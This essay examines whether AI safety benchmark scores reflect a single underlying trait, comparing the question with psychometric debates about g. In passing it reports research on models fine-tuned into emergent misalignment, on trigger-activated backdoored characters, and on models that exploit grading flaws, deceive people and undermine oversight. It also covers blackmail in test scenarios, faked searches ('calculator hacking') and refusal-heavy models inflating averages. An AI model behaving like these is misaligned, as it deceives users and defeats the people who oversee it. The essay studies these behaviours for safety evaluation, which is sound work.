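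R-Judge shows that the choice of scoring method can also create a link with capability. Its official score, F1 for the unsafe records, correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly, calculated from the same answers, correlated at only 0.16. The official score is also a poor measure of judgement, because a program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

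Wang and colleagues also compared capability, which they measured by combining MMLU and GPQA, with three outcomes from outside these benchmarks. One was success at customer-service tasks for a retailer. Another was how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, and the last was resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. For the two safety outcomes, they later added newer models:

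| Outcome | Correlation with capability, original models | After adding newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Among the original models, the more capable ones were better at their jobs and more willing to blackmail. The link with blackmail may not hold up, since the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail was 0.07 among the 19 added models alone. Nothing in the 40 models suggests a correlation close to the 0.72 that Petrova and Burden found for their factor, though these results don't show that capability makes models worse.

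Both studies can be right. Many of Petrova and Burden's scenarios are conversations in which a good answer takes some understanding, so ability should help. But an agent also needs ability to carry out blackmail or follow a harmful instruction through to the end. The models differ too, since most of those in the audit are older.

The audit's most useful evidence against the "just capability" view is that equally able models behaved very differently. Among the more capable models, the rate of avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 1% to 100%. Large differences between developers remained after the team adjusted for capability, though each developer contributed only a few models. Some of these differences could still come from abilities the adjustment missed, because MMLU and GPQA test what a model knows, not how well it plans or uses tools.

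AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks also correlated at 0.72 after the team removed the effect of capability (by coincidence, the same figure as Petrova and Burden's). The estimate is uncertain, with an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from 19 models, but it fits the other evidence that models differ in their general readiness to go along with harmful requests. It is not evidence about honesty or accepting shutdown.

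### Should capability be taken out?

A safety score may need to be adjusted for capability. Suppose a mathematics exam consists of long word problems, and some children fail because they read badly. A teacher who wants to measure mathematical ability should remove the effect of reading. Similarly, a model might get a low mark for honesty because it lost track of a long conversation. Its mark would rise once it could follow the conversation, but that should not count as a gain in honesty. People who already know a model's capability can also use the adjustment to check whether the safety score adds any information.

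Driving is a better comparison for other behaviours. Good eyesight makes people safer drivers by helping them see pedestrians. If we adjusted drivers' safety records for eyesight, a nearly blind driver who crashed less often than other nearly blind drivers would get an excellent score, even though he shouldn't be on the road. A model that recognises a fraud and declines to help with it is likewise safer because it is more capable. Adjusting its safety score for capability would leave out part of what makes its conduct good.

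Similarly, Kearns treats size as one of the causes of the capabilities he wants to measure, rather than as contamination to subtract from the scores. An account of safe behaviour could treat capability the same way, as a cause of some behaviours and an obstacle to others.

Capability might also have no effect on conduct, and the two might rise together only because developers who can afford the strongest models can also afford large safety teams. Capability would then be a rough indicator of how much safety training a model has had. Adjusting for capability is usually meant to show what safety training has achieved beyond making models more able, but in this case it would remove some of the training's effect.

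As with lie scales, the adjusted figure is the same in all these cases, so it can't show which one applies. Someone choosing a model to deploy mostly needs the unadjusted score, because harm to users matters even when it results from the model's poor understanding. Someone asking whether a new training method makes models safer needs a comparison at equal capability, ideally between two versions of the same model that differ only in the method.

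## What evidence can tell a common cause from its rivals?

Training two copies of a model differently and comparing them is an experiment, and experiments can distinguish between explanations that fit the same correlations. The explanations imply different effects on the other scores when someone changes one part of the system. Psychologists can rarely make such changes in people, so they have had to learn from accidents such as strokes. Several teams have deliberately made such changes in language models.

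### Why one table of correlations can't decide

Factor models, which put an unobserved variable behind the scores, and network models, which link the scores directly, can fit the same data equally well. For data with two possible values, such as pass and fail, *Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) showed that three models with different explanations of the same associations are mathematically equivalent, so a fit of any one can be interpreted in all three ways. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* describes the more general result that for every network model there is a factor model that implies the same correlations, and vice versa.

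The factor model equivalent to a given network, or the network equivalent to a given factor model, is often one that nobody would propose. If some pairs of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours have no direct link, the matching factor model can need 36 factors, with loadings tied together by rules that have no obvious meaning. Conversely, a one-factor model matches a network in which every score is linked to every other and the strengths of the links follow a strict pattern. The models that people believe in are therefore not always equivalent, and data can sometimes distinguish them.

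One way to tell a common cause from its rivals is to look at *partial correlations*, the correlations that remain between two scores after holding the other scores constant. If three scores each load 0.7 on a single factor, every pair correlates at 0.49. Holding the third score constant lowers the correlation between the other two only to 0.33, because the third score is an imperfect measure of the factor. Suppose instead that there is no factor, and the first score affects the second, which affects the third, each with a strength of 0.7. The first and third scores again correlate at 0.49, but holding the second constant reduces their correlation to zero.

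In a one-factor model, a partial correlation always has the same sign as the ordinary correlation and is smaller in size, but never zero. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* bases a test on this. The researcher counts how many partial correlations in the data change sign or grow, then simulates 1,000 datasets each from the best-fitting factor model and the best-fitting network model to see which model produces that count more often.

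The test would be of little use on Petrova and Burden's data. If 37 scores all correlate at 0.54, a one-factor model gives partial correlations of only 0.54 / (1 + 35 × 0.54), or 0.03, which is hard to distinguish from zero even in a large sample. The data's 24 models are also too few to calculate them, because there are more scores to hold constant than models. The test can also distinguish a common factor only from networks with missing links. Mutual strengthening with equal interactions and Thomson's random overlap both imply the same correlations as a single factor, so both would pass as one-factor models.

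Van Bork and colleagues, writing about a proposed general factor of mental disorder, say that researchers in that field, like those studying intelligence and personality, choose between models that are nearly indistinguishable statistically but mean very different things. A small chance difference in the sample can therefore decide which theory researchers accept.

### Differences between people and causes inside one

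Even a factor that fits the data perfectly may describe only differences between test-takers and nothing inside any one of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) illustrates this with an imaginary test item that asks Einstein to continue the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, keeps them in working memory, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. This process involves perception, memory and insight, but no step involves general intelligence, which we need only to explain why Einstein gets more items right than somebody else.

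They accept that differences in intelligence may cause differences in scores between people. They object to the further claim that intelligence, as the factor model defines it, had a causal effect inside Einstein's head. They contrast intelligence with height. Platform shoes let a short man reach the shelf that a taller man reaches without them, so changing one person's height has the same effect as swapping him for a taller person. Nobody has shown that changing one person's intelligence likewise has the same effect as swapping him for a more intelligent person.

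Borsboom and colleagues describe a simulation in which Peter Molenaar and colleagues tested whether differences between people reveal the structure within each person. One simulated person's scores varied over time along one dimension, another's along two, and so on. A model with one or two factors fit everyone's scores at a single moment very well, even though most of the individuals had a different structure.

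Weinberger (2015) objected that a variable can't be a cause unless it has effects within individuals. Borsboom (2015) replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* and credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. If Weinberger is right, people who call g a common cause still have to explain how it works within one person.

Borsboom and colleagues also point out that a perfectly stable trait would explain differences between people but no changes within them. A finished language model's parameters are likewise fixed, so Petrova and Burden's table doesn't show how honesty and corrigibility would change together within one model. But researchers can copy the model and train the copies, which creates the variation within one individual that psychologists seldom get.

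### What each account predicts

*Latent Variable Models and Networks* uses depression as an example. Suppose a patient who sleeps badly, worries and can't concentrate takes sleeping pills. If the symptoms affect one another, better sleep should improve concentration by an amount that depends on how strongly sleep affects it. If a single underlying disorder causes all three symptoms, pills that act only on sleep should change only sleep, just as drilling a boy in French should change only his French.

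The accounts of safety scores differ in similar ways:

| Account | What someone changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | the cause itself | all scores move, in proportion to their loadings |
| Overlapping elements | one element | the scores that use it move and the others stay |
| Mutual strengthening | one behaviour | the others follow gradually, according to the strength of the links |
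| Shared method | the judge or the format | the correlations shrink, although the models behave as before |
| Developers' priorities | one behaviour in one model | only that behaviour moves |

The prediction in the first row is the strictest. In Petrova and Burden's data, the loadings are 0.963 for strategic deception, 0.809 for privacy protection, 0.493 for prefill attacks and 0.468 for corrigibility. If a treatment worked only through a common cause and improved strategic deception by one standard deviation across the models, it should improve privacy protection by 0.84 standard deviations, resistance to prefill attacks by 0.51 and corrigibility by 0.49. A treatment that improved privacy protection but not corrigibility would count against the common-cause account, provided the corrigibility test left room for improvement.

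Defenders of a common cause can accommodate some uneven results by placing smaller factors beneath the general one, as psychologists do with g. Honesty training might then move a factor for honesty as well as general alignment, and the behaviours related to honesty would gain more than their loadings on the general factor predict. This is reasonable if the defenders name the smaller factors before the experiment, but if they can name them afterwards, no result could count against a general factor.

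### Damage to one part of the brain

Strokes and injuries can damage a small part of the brain and leave the rest intact, so they serve as crude experiments. Protzko and Colom (2021), in *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, compared findings on small lesions of the cortex with the causal predictions of several models. The lesions impaired some abilities and not others. Protzko and Colom conclude that this contradicts network models, mutualism, process sampling and investment theory. The pattern fits models with g above or alongside more specific abilities, and possibly one form of Thomson's bonds model.

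The argument against mutualism starts from its prediction that losing one ability should weaken the others. If 16 abilities have equal limits and all help one another with a strength of 0.05, as in van der Maas and colleagues' simulation, each settles at four times its limit. If a lesion wipes out one of them, the other fifteen lose its direct and indirect help and should eventually settle at 3.33 times their limits, a fall of 17%. Under mutualism, a stroke that destroyed a patient's vocabulary should therefore slowly weaken his reasoning and spatial skill too.

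A defender of mutualism could answer that abilities help one another grow but don't need that help once they have grown. The growth equation makes each ability depend on the others permanently, but it could be modified to fit this answer. The better test would then be an injury in early childhood, before the abilities have developed.

The verdict on process sampling is less convincing. Kovacs and Conway cite the same sort of evidence in favour of process overlap theory. On their account, a lesion could damage a process that only verbal tests use, which would lower only verbal scores. Only damage to a shared executive process should lower scores widely. In Thomson's model, too, the effect depends on which elements are damaged. Destroying a random tenth of them would lower every score slightly, but if elements that lie close together in the brain serve the same tests, a lesion would lower only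 the scores on those tests.

Local damage favours a general factor only because, in a g model, damage to vocabulary doesn't lower g and so doesn't impair reasoning. The evidence therefore shows that specific abilities can fail separately, which a g model permits, but leaves open whether g corresponds to anything real.

Defenders can point to more direct evidence. *Multivariate lesion behavior mapping of general cognitive ability* mapped where lesions go with low g and with poor working memory in patients with focal brain damage, then used the maps to predict deficits in a separate group of 101 people who had recently had a stroke. The predictions correlated at 0.42 with the patients' observed g, so the location of the damage predicted about 18% of the variance in g. The researchers take working memory to be a key mechanism behind g.

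Some lesions lower the general score more than others, as we should expect if g depends on particular regions. Process overlap theory also predicts this, since working memory relies on the executive processes that many tests share. The index model allows it too, because a general score is a kind of total, which falls when damage affects several of its parts. The lesion evidence would favour a common cause only if, in patient after patient, the deficits on the separate tests were proportional to their g loadings, and a correlation with the overall score doesn't show that.

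### Practice and rising scores

Training is another intervention, and its effects seem to be narrow. Van der Maas and colleagues note that *transfer*, the improvement of one ability through practice at another, is often weak in cognitive development and limited to related abilities.

Narrow transfer is consistent with every account, though it seems to count against a general ability. If g exists and practice doesn't change it, only the practised tests should improve. If tests overlap, practice should help those that share something with the practised task. Van der Maas and colleagues argue that narrow transfer also fits mutualism, because their model needs only weak and scattered interactions to produce a positive manifold. Defenders of g can add that the lack of a way to raise it isn't evidence that it doesn't exist, since height is real even though no exercise makes adults taller.

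A treatment that raised scores broadly would be more informative, but only if someone checked the pattern of the gains. A year of school could raise scores on every subtest in an intelligence battery through separate lessons in reading, arithmetic and reasoning, without changing any general ability. If schooling raised g, the gains should be largest on the tests with the highest g loadings, whether or not teachers covered their content, and small on those with low loadings.

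The rise in scores over the twentieth century fails this check, because people gained far more on Raven's matrices than on vocabulary, although both load highly on g. Defenders of g can accept this result if they attribute the rise to specific abilities.

### Bad advice about cars

Experiments on language models have found much wider transfer. In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests answered with code that had security holes. The model went on to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

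Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI extended the finding in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, then asked them 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intention to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct advice didn't. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

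Misalignment rates depend heavily on the model and the data. Turner and colleagues (2025), cited by the OpenAI team, got misaligned answers 40% of the time from a 14-billion-parameter model, while 99% of its answers were coherent. When OpenAI mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but only when three-quarters of the code was insecure.

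The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, so the training can hardly have taught the model many separate vices. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment may already exist in the model and be easy to switch on. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained models.

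These results don't fit the idea that safety scores rise together only because developers work on many behaviours at once. The models recommended bank robbery although nobody had trained them to do so. Bad advice about cars and bad advice about money must share something inside the model, or one must affect the other.

### One direction or several

To find what was shared, the OpenAI team used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that became most active after the bad training. They then added each feature to the original GPT-4o's activity, a technique called *steering*, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

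The strongest of the ten, which the team named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the retrained models behave better. It was also more active in every misaligned model they examined than in any of the aligned ones.

This is closer to finding the measles virus than anything in the research on g. The researchers identified the feature by looking inside the model, and when they changed it, many kinds of answers changed. But they had selected the ten features for their effect on a single misalignment score, so all ten would be expected to raise that score. The features' effects on separate behaviours are more informative, and these differ. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas a feature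 related to sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

The retrained models also differed from one another. Those trained on insecure code were less misaligned overall and made fewer factual errors, but they more often mentioned a wish for control or a violation of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Models trained on subtly wrong advice recommended fewer illegal acts than models trained on obvious nonsense. No model's mix of faults matched the effects of any single feature.

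If a single dimension lay behind these results, every treatment would produce a profile of the same shape at a different height, but the shapes differ. The profiles look more like the result of several causes with overlapping effects, roughly as the sampling account describes, or of a general factor with strong narrower factors beneath it. The ten features might also depend on one another in ways the experiment didn't show, and the team acknowledges that it knows little about how they interact.

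A clearer exception came when the team trained models to exploit flaws in how real programming tasks were marked. These models scored 0% on the 44 questions, so they weren't broadly malicious, but they deceived people and undermined oversight more often than before. Deception can evidently increase without broad malice, although the toxic persona was also somewhat more active in these models.

Training on only about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the malicious answers of a model previously trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, but the model retrained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The insecure-code training seems to have changed something general and something specific, and the health advice repaired mainly the general part. This is the study's strongest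 evidence for a general factor, since a g model with specific abilities beneath it predicts this pattern.

### Evil, flattering and inventive

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that the effects of fine-tuning spread because it changes a model's character rather than its knowledge. They had a model answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars in one of three characters: evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. They then trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on the answers.

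Each character carried over to subjects the training didn't cover. Training on evil answers made models far more misaligned than training on OpenAI's wrong advice, which produced almost no misalignment. The models trained on evil answers also kept their scores on the MMLU knowledge test, while training on wrong advice lowered those scores.

This directly conflicts with the OpenAI results. The models here are probably much smaller than GPT-4o, and the two teams used different judges. Either difference might explain the conflict, though size alone may not be enough, because Turner and colleagues got strong effects at 14 billion parameters. Whatever the reason, the spread from bad advice to malice isn't a fixed property of language models.

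It is also less surprising for a model trained on evil answers about health to give evil answers about cars than for a model trained on insecure code to do so, because the evil training answers already express the trait being tested. The important question for a general factor is whether evil training also makes a model more sycophantic and more inclined to invent facts. In their main results, Su and colleagues score each model on the character it was trained for. These results show that a trait spreads across subjects, as a refusal habit spreads across the categories of MultiJail, but they don't show that training one trait strengthens others. Su and colleagues don't claim that character is the only hidden variable behind misalignment.

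In another experiment, the training data mixed 500 bad examples that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, with 500 good examples that didn't. The models behaved almost normally until the trigger appeared, then took on the trained character. Such a model has no single position on a general factor, because a benchmark would place it near the top without the trigger and near the bottom with it.

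### Do all the scores come back together?

The common-cause hypothesis also predicts that if one treatment raises the cause and a second brings it halfway back, every score should return about halfway. Researchers can check this without knowing any loadings.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, collected suitable data, although they were asking a different question. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, then on the same questions with correct answers. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were, how often the models chose harmful options in hypothetical scenarios, and how harmful the models rated themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

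| Measure | Original models | After wrong answers | After correct answers | Share of the rise reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Harmful intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 83% |

All three measures rose and fell together, which supports some shared mechanism, but they didn't fall by the same proportion. After the second round of training, the models described themselves as nearly harmless and chose harmless options, but many of their actual responses were still harmful. This gap was widest in the two smaller models.

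A similar mismatch appears when the scores rise. Training on insecure code raised harmful responses to 0.39, half the increase that training on trivia produced, but raised harmful intentions to only 0.19, a fifth of the increase from trivia.

The scoring explains some of this. Vaugrante and colleagues took ten responses to each prompt and kept only the most harmful. If each response is either harmful or not, a model that responds harmfully 5% of the time will produce at least one harmful response in a set of ten 40% of the time, so the measure stays high after most of the harm has gone. Converting the averages to single responses on that assumption raises the share reversed from 44% to about 56%, still well short of 90%.

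Across 15 models, the three measures correlated between 0.79 and 0.90, and Vaugrante and colleagues take this as a sign of "a shared underlying alignment state". The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because only three of the models were originals and the researchers had deliberately spoiled or repaired the other twelve through training. Measures that this training happened to raise together would correlate strongly across such a set, whether they shared one cause or several.

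### A fuller experiment

The studies so far have mostly trained bad behaviour into models. Jagadeesh and colleagues instead trained good behaviour with health conversations, which improved scores on 17 of 19 evaluations on other subjects. The effect transferred broadly, but a single treatment can't show whether all the behaviours depend on one cause, because a treatment that affected three separate causes would also improve many scores.

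Researchers could test the pattern by comparing several treatments. They could train one copy of a model on honesty, another on privacy, a third on accepting shutdown and a fourth on neutral material for comparison, then measure every behaviour in every copy. Suppose honesty training raised three behaviours that none of the copies had practised by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 standard deviations. If privacy training worked through the same single cause half as strongly, it should raise them by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If it raised them by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 instead, the two treatments would have acted on different things.

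Measuring the copies several times during training would help to identify mutual strengthening, because if it is occurring, the other behaviours should change later than the trained one. Using a second judge and a second format would show how much of the transfer is a change in writing style. The experiment would also need models from more than one developer, because otherwise the results might reflect only how one company builds its models.

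Such an experiment could find a strong common cause within every model and still not explain Petrova and Burden's general factor. A glass of brandy before an exam would have lowered the marks of Spearman's schoolboys in Classics, French and mathematics, but it wouldn't explain why some sober boys did better than others. Fine-tuning on insecure code may be similar, since it puts a model in a state that ordinary models are seldom in.

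To connect the two levels, researchers would have to measure the toxic persona, or something like it, in models that nobody has tampered with. The OpenAI team's features come from GPT-4o, so someone would first have to find their counterparts in Claude, Mistral and the other models. If the feature were least active in the models with the highest general scores, that pattern would help explain why finished models differ. Something else would have to explain the differences if the feature were almost inactive in all 24.

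## Is a single safety score useful if no single trait lies behind it?

A score can predict an outcome without measuring its cause. If the safety scores of language models have no common cause, an average of them might still help people choose between models. Psychologists have already had much of this argument about g.

### Prediction without a cause

In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argue that if mutualism is right, g is an index with no causal role. The same follows from the sampling account. They conclude that looking for a gene or brain area "for g" would be fruitless, just as it would be to look for the location of health in the body. Parts of intelligence, such as working memory, may still have their own brain processes.

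A gene that raised the limit on memory would indirectly raise other abilities too, so researchers could still find many genes that correlate with the general score, even if none of them were a gene for g.

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom would choose an index mainly by its predictive value, so they consider the best intelligence test to be the one that best predicts success at school, at work or in society. In an extended version of mutualism, in which a person's surroundings also help abilities grow, they would even count the number of books someone owns towards the score.

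The books show what is wrong with judging an index only by its predictions. Parental income may also predict school results, but including it in a test would make the test describe the pupil less well, even as its predictions improved. A safety index could go wrong in the same way. All three Claude models finished in the top four of Petrova and Burden's ranking, so a model's developer probably helps to predict its score. But an index that gave credit for the developer would be least useful when a developer whose models are usually safe released an unsafe one.

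The case for g as a predictor is strong. *g as bridge model* (Curry, 2021) cites Gottfredson (1997) for the finding that, among psychological measures, only conscientiousness rivals g in predicting education, job complexity and socioeconomic status. However, IQ tests may partly measure ambition, patience and test-taking skill, as Block and Dworkin suggested in 1974. These qualities also help people at school and work, so g's ability to predict success could have little to do with reasoning. This isn't a problem for prediction unless pupils are coached in test-taking and their scores rise by more than their prospects.

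Curry accepts most of the mutualism account but thinks g can still explain something. He grants that g is a poor measure both of what people mean by "smart", which varies between cultures, and of what happens in the brain. In his view it is a good *bridge model*, a simplified description of how two things are related. It includes only the workings of the mind that affect what people call intelligence, and the kinds of intelligence that depend on those workings. Schools and employers reward people for achieving things those institutions value, not for having efficient brains, so Curry expects g to predict success better than a direct measure of either "smartness" or brain processes would.

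A critic could reply that the explanation works without g, because abilities strengthen one another, society rewards some of them, and g just summarises the result. Curry could answer that any model leaves out detail to make a relationship visible. That seems fair, but an index depends on the tests in it, so a different set of tests would show a different relationship. His defence is most convincing in societies that value roughly what IQ tests measure.

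### Four uses for one score

Whether a general safety score needs a common cause depends on its use:

| Use | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ranking models | agreed weights for the behaviours |
| Predicting untested behaviours | correlations that hold for new behaviours, models and conditions |
| Replacing many tests with a few | correlations that hold for new models and conditions |
| Choosing what to train | an account of what causes what |

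### Ranking models

A ranking needs weights because models have different strengths. Wang and colleagues scored Amazon's Nova-Pro at 0.60 for resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads and 0.75 for not completing harmful tasks. GPT-4o scored 0.90 and 0.47. If resisting hidden instructions gets 60% of the weight, GPT-4o ranks higher, 0.73 to 0.66. If it gets 40%, Nova-Pro ranks higher, 0.69 to 0.64. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails could reasonably give more weight to resisting hidden instructions, and one that offers an agent to the public could give more to not completing harmful tasks.

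A plain average doesn't avoid the choice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that it gives extra weight to any behaviour that several benchmarks test, and that a model can raise its average by refusing indiscriminately. Five of their eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless ones. On those six, a model that refused everything could score 100% five times and 0% once, for an average of 83%. A model that responded correctly 80% of the time on every benchmark would rank below it. If the five refusal tests shared half the weight and OR-Bench-Hard had the other half, the model that refused everything would drop to 50%.

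Even with agreed weights, a ranking only supports comparisons between models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) proposes a way to check comparative safety scores where no suitable benchmark exists, using Norwegian public services as an example. If the scores passed those checks, a difference between two models' scores would be meaningful, but this wouldn't prove that the scores reflect safety in real use.

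### Predicting an untested behaviour

Suppose that two behaviours correlate at 0.54, the average in Petrova and Burden's data, and that a model is one standard deviation above average on the first. Its expected score on the second is 0.54 standard deviations above average. The spread around that prediction has a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.54²) = 0.84

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the model has a 26% chance of being below average on the second behaviour, because that would require it to fall more than 0.54 / 0.84 = 0.64 of these smaller standard deviations short of the prediction. Without the first score, the chance would be 50%.

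A general score predicts a new behaviour better than a single behaviour does. If the 37 behaviours and a new one all correlated with each other at 0.54, the total of the 37 would correlate with the new one at 0.73. A model one standard deviation above average on the total would then have about a one-in-seven chance of being below average on the new behaviour. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly help, because the correlation can't exceed √0.54, or about 0.735.

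These odds apply only if the new behaviour resembles the old ones. If it were more like self-preservation, which had a loading of −0.113, the general score would be almost useless for predicting it. The failures that people most want to anticipate may be the ones that least resemble the behaviours already tested.

Being above average also doesn't make a model safe. Curry points out that g only compares people with one another, whereas psychologists can measure one person's working memory on a scale with a true zero. A score on the general alignment factor likewise only compares a model with the others tested. Petrova and Burden count 4 out of 5 as a pass, but the 24 models averaged only 2.56 on privacy protection, so a model could be somewhat better than average and still fail most of the scenarios.

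The correlations may not hold for other models either. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those that were better at recognising harmless records of agents' actions tended to complete more of the harmful tasks they were given, so the correlation between the two safety scores was −0.64. With 18 models it was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven from those 18 gave correlations of at least 0.5 in either direction. The component that best summarises one set of scores may also not be the best predictor of others. Kearns found that summaries of capability scores based on principal components were worse at predicting results on unfamiliar benchmarks than his own model, which takes the size of the AI models into account.

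### Do safety scores predict behaviour in deployment?

Nobody seems to have tested whether the general alignment factor predicts behaviour in real use. Petrova and Burden leave comparisons with incident reports and user complaints to future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It describes an experiment in which training models to sound warm made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. The warmer models still scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

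The most direct evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study that compared two ways of forecasting how often a new model would misbehave in ChatGPT. One used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, a set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. The other took a random sample of recent conversations, cut each off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. After release, the researchers measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic.

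When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the Challenging Prompts tests correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The simulated conversations were right 92% of the time on the same cases. One possible reason is that prompts chosen because they made an old model misbehave show whether the new model has the same weaknesses, but are less suited to finding new ones.

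The simulation's predicted rates correlated at 0.91 with the real ones on a logarithmic scale, but that could largely be because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of all 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35.2.

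These results don't show that a general safety score is useless, because Williams and colleagues made a separate forecast for each category and never tested a combined one. They also studied successive models from a single developer. Distinguishing GPT-5.2 from GPT-5.4 is probably harder than distinguishing Claude from Mistral, and a general score might be good enough for the easier comparison. But a developer deciding whether to release its next model has to make the harder comparison, and even tests aimed at particular kinds of misbehaviour did poorly at that.

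The simulation could succeed where the tests failed because it kept the conditions of real use. It needs only conversations like those the new model will have, not a correlation between different behaviours. Outsiders can try a weaker version with public data. Using WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the researchers were right 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would do better.

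### Replacing many tests with a few

Short tests can closely reproduce the results of long ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose questions using three-quarters of their models and tried those questions on the rest. About ten questions, each picked according to the model's earlier answers, nearly reproduced the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. This reduced the testing needed by at least 97%.

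Spreading a short test's fixed number of questions across all eight benchmarks, instead of concentrating them on truthfulness, lowered its correlation with the full TruthfulQA ranking from 0.73 to 0.60. If a single trait lay behind all the benchmarks, the source of the questions would have mattered much less.

A short test also has the limits of the long one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark's scores doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment, or that the same questions will stay informative for future models. They drew their held-out models at random from the same collection as the others, so the experiment couldn't test for changes in later generations of models.

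### What happens when developers aim at the proxies?

Correlations between behaviours can justify using a few of them as proxies for the rest, but they can't show which behaviour to train. A developer has to find that out by experiment, as OpenAI did with its health conversations.

Once people act on the proxies, the correlations can change, and selection alone weakens them. Suppose a company tests many models on one behaviour and keeps the top tenth. On a second behaviour that correlates with the first at 0.54, the kept models will average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean of all the models tested. But because the kept models differ little on the first behaviour, the correlation among them is only 0.26. The proxy is therefore useful for making a shortlist but a poor guide to which model on it is safest.

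Training on the proxies can do more damage, because it can raise a score without improving anything the score used to indicate. Suppose developers train on the first behaviour to different extents, and the training doesn't improve the second. If the gains have the same standard deviation across models as the original scores, and are unrelated to them, the correlation between the two behaviours falls from 0.54 to 0.54 / √2, or 0.38. If the gains have twice that standard deviation, it falls to 0.24.

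If every developer made the same gain on the proxy, the correlation would stay at 0.54 but the predictions would be wrong. After a rise of one standard deviation on the proxy, people would expect a rise of 0.54 standard deviations on the other behaviour, which would not have changed. If the proxy were a refusal test, the training could also make the model worse at answering harmless requests.

None of this requires cheating. Kearns notes that models can memorise benchmark questions that appear in their training data, and that selective reporting of results has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Petrova and Burden have published all their scenarios. That lets other researchers check the results, but later models may train on the scenarios, even if nobody intends it.

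Evaluators can guard against this by keeping some behaviours secret, so that developers can't use them to train or select models. They can then check whether the short test still predicts those behaviours in each new generation of models. If scores on the short test keep rising while scores on the secret behaviours stay flat, the short test has stopped working as a proxy.
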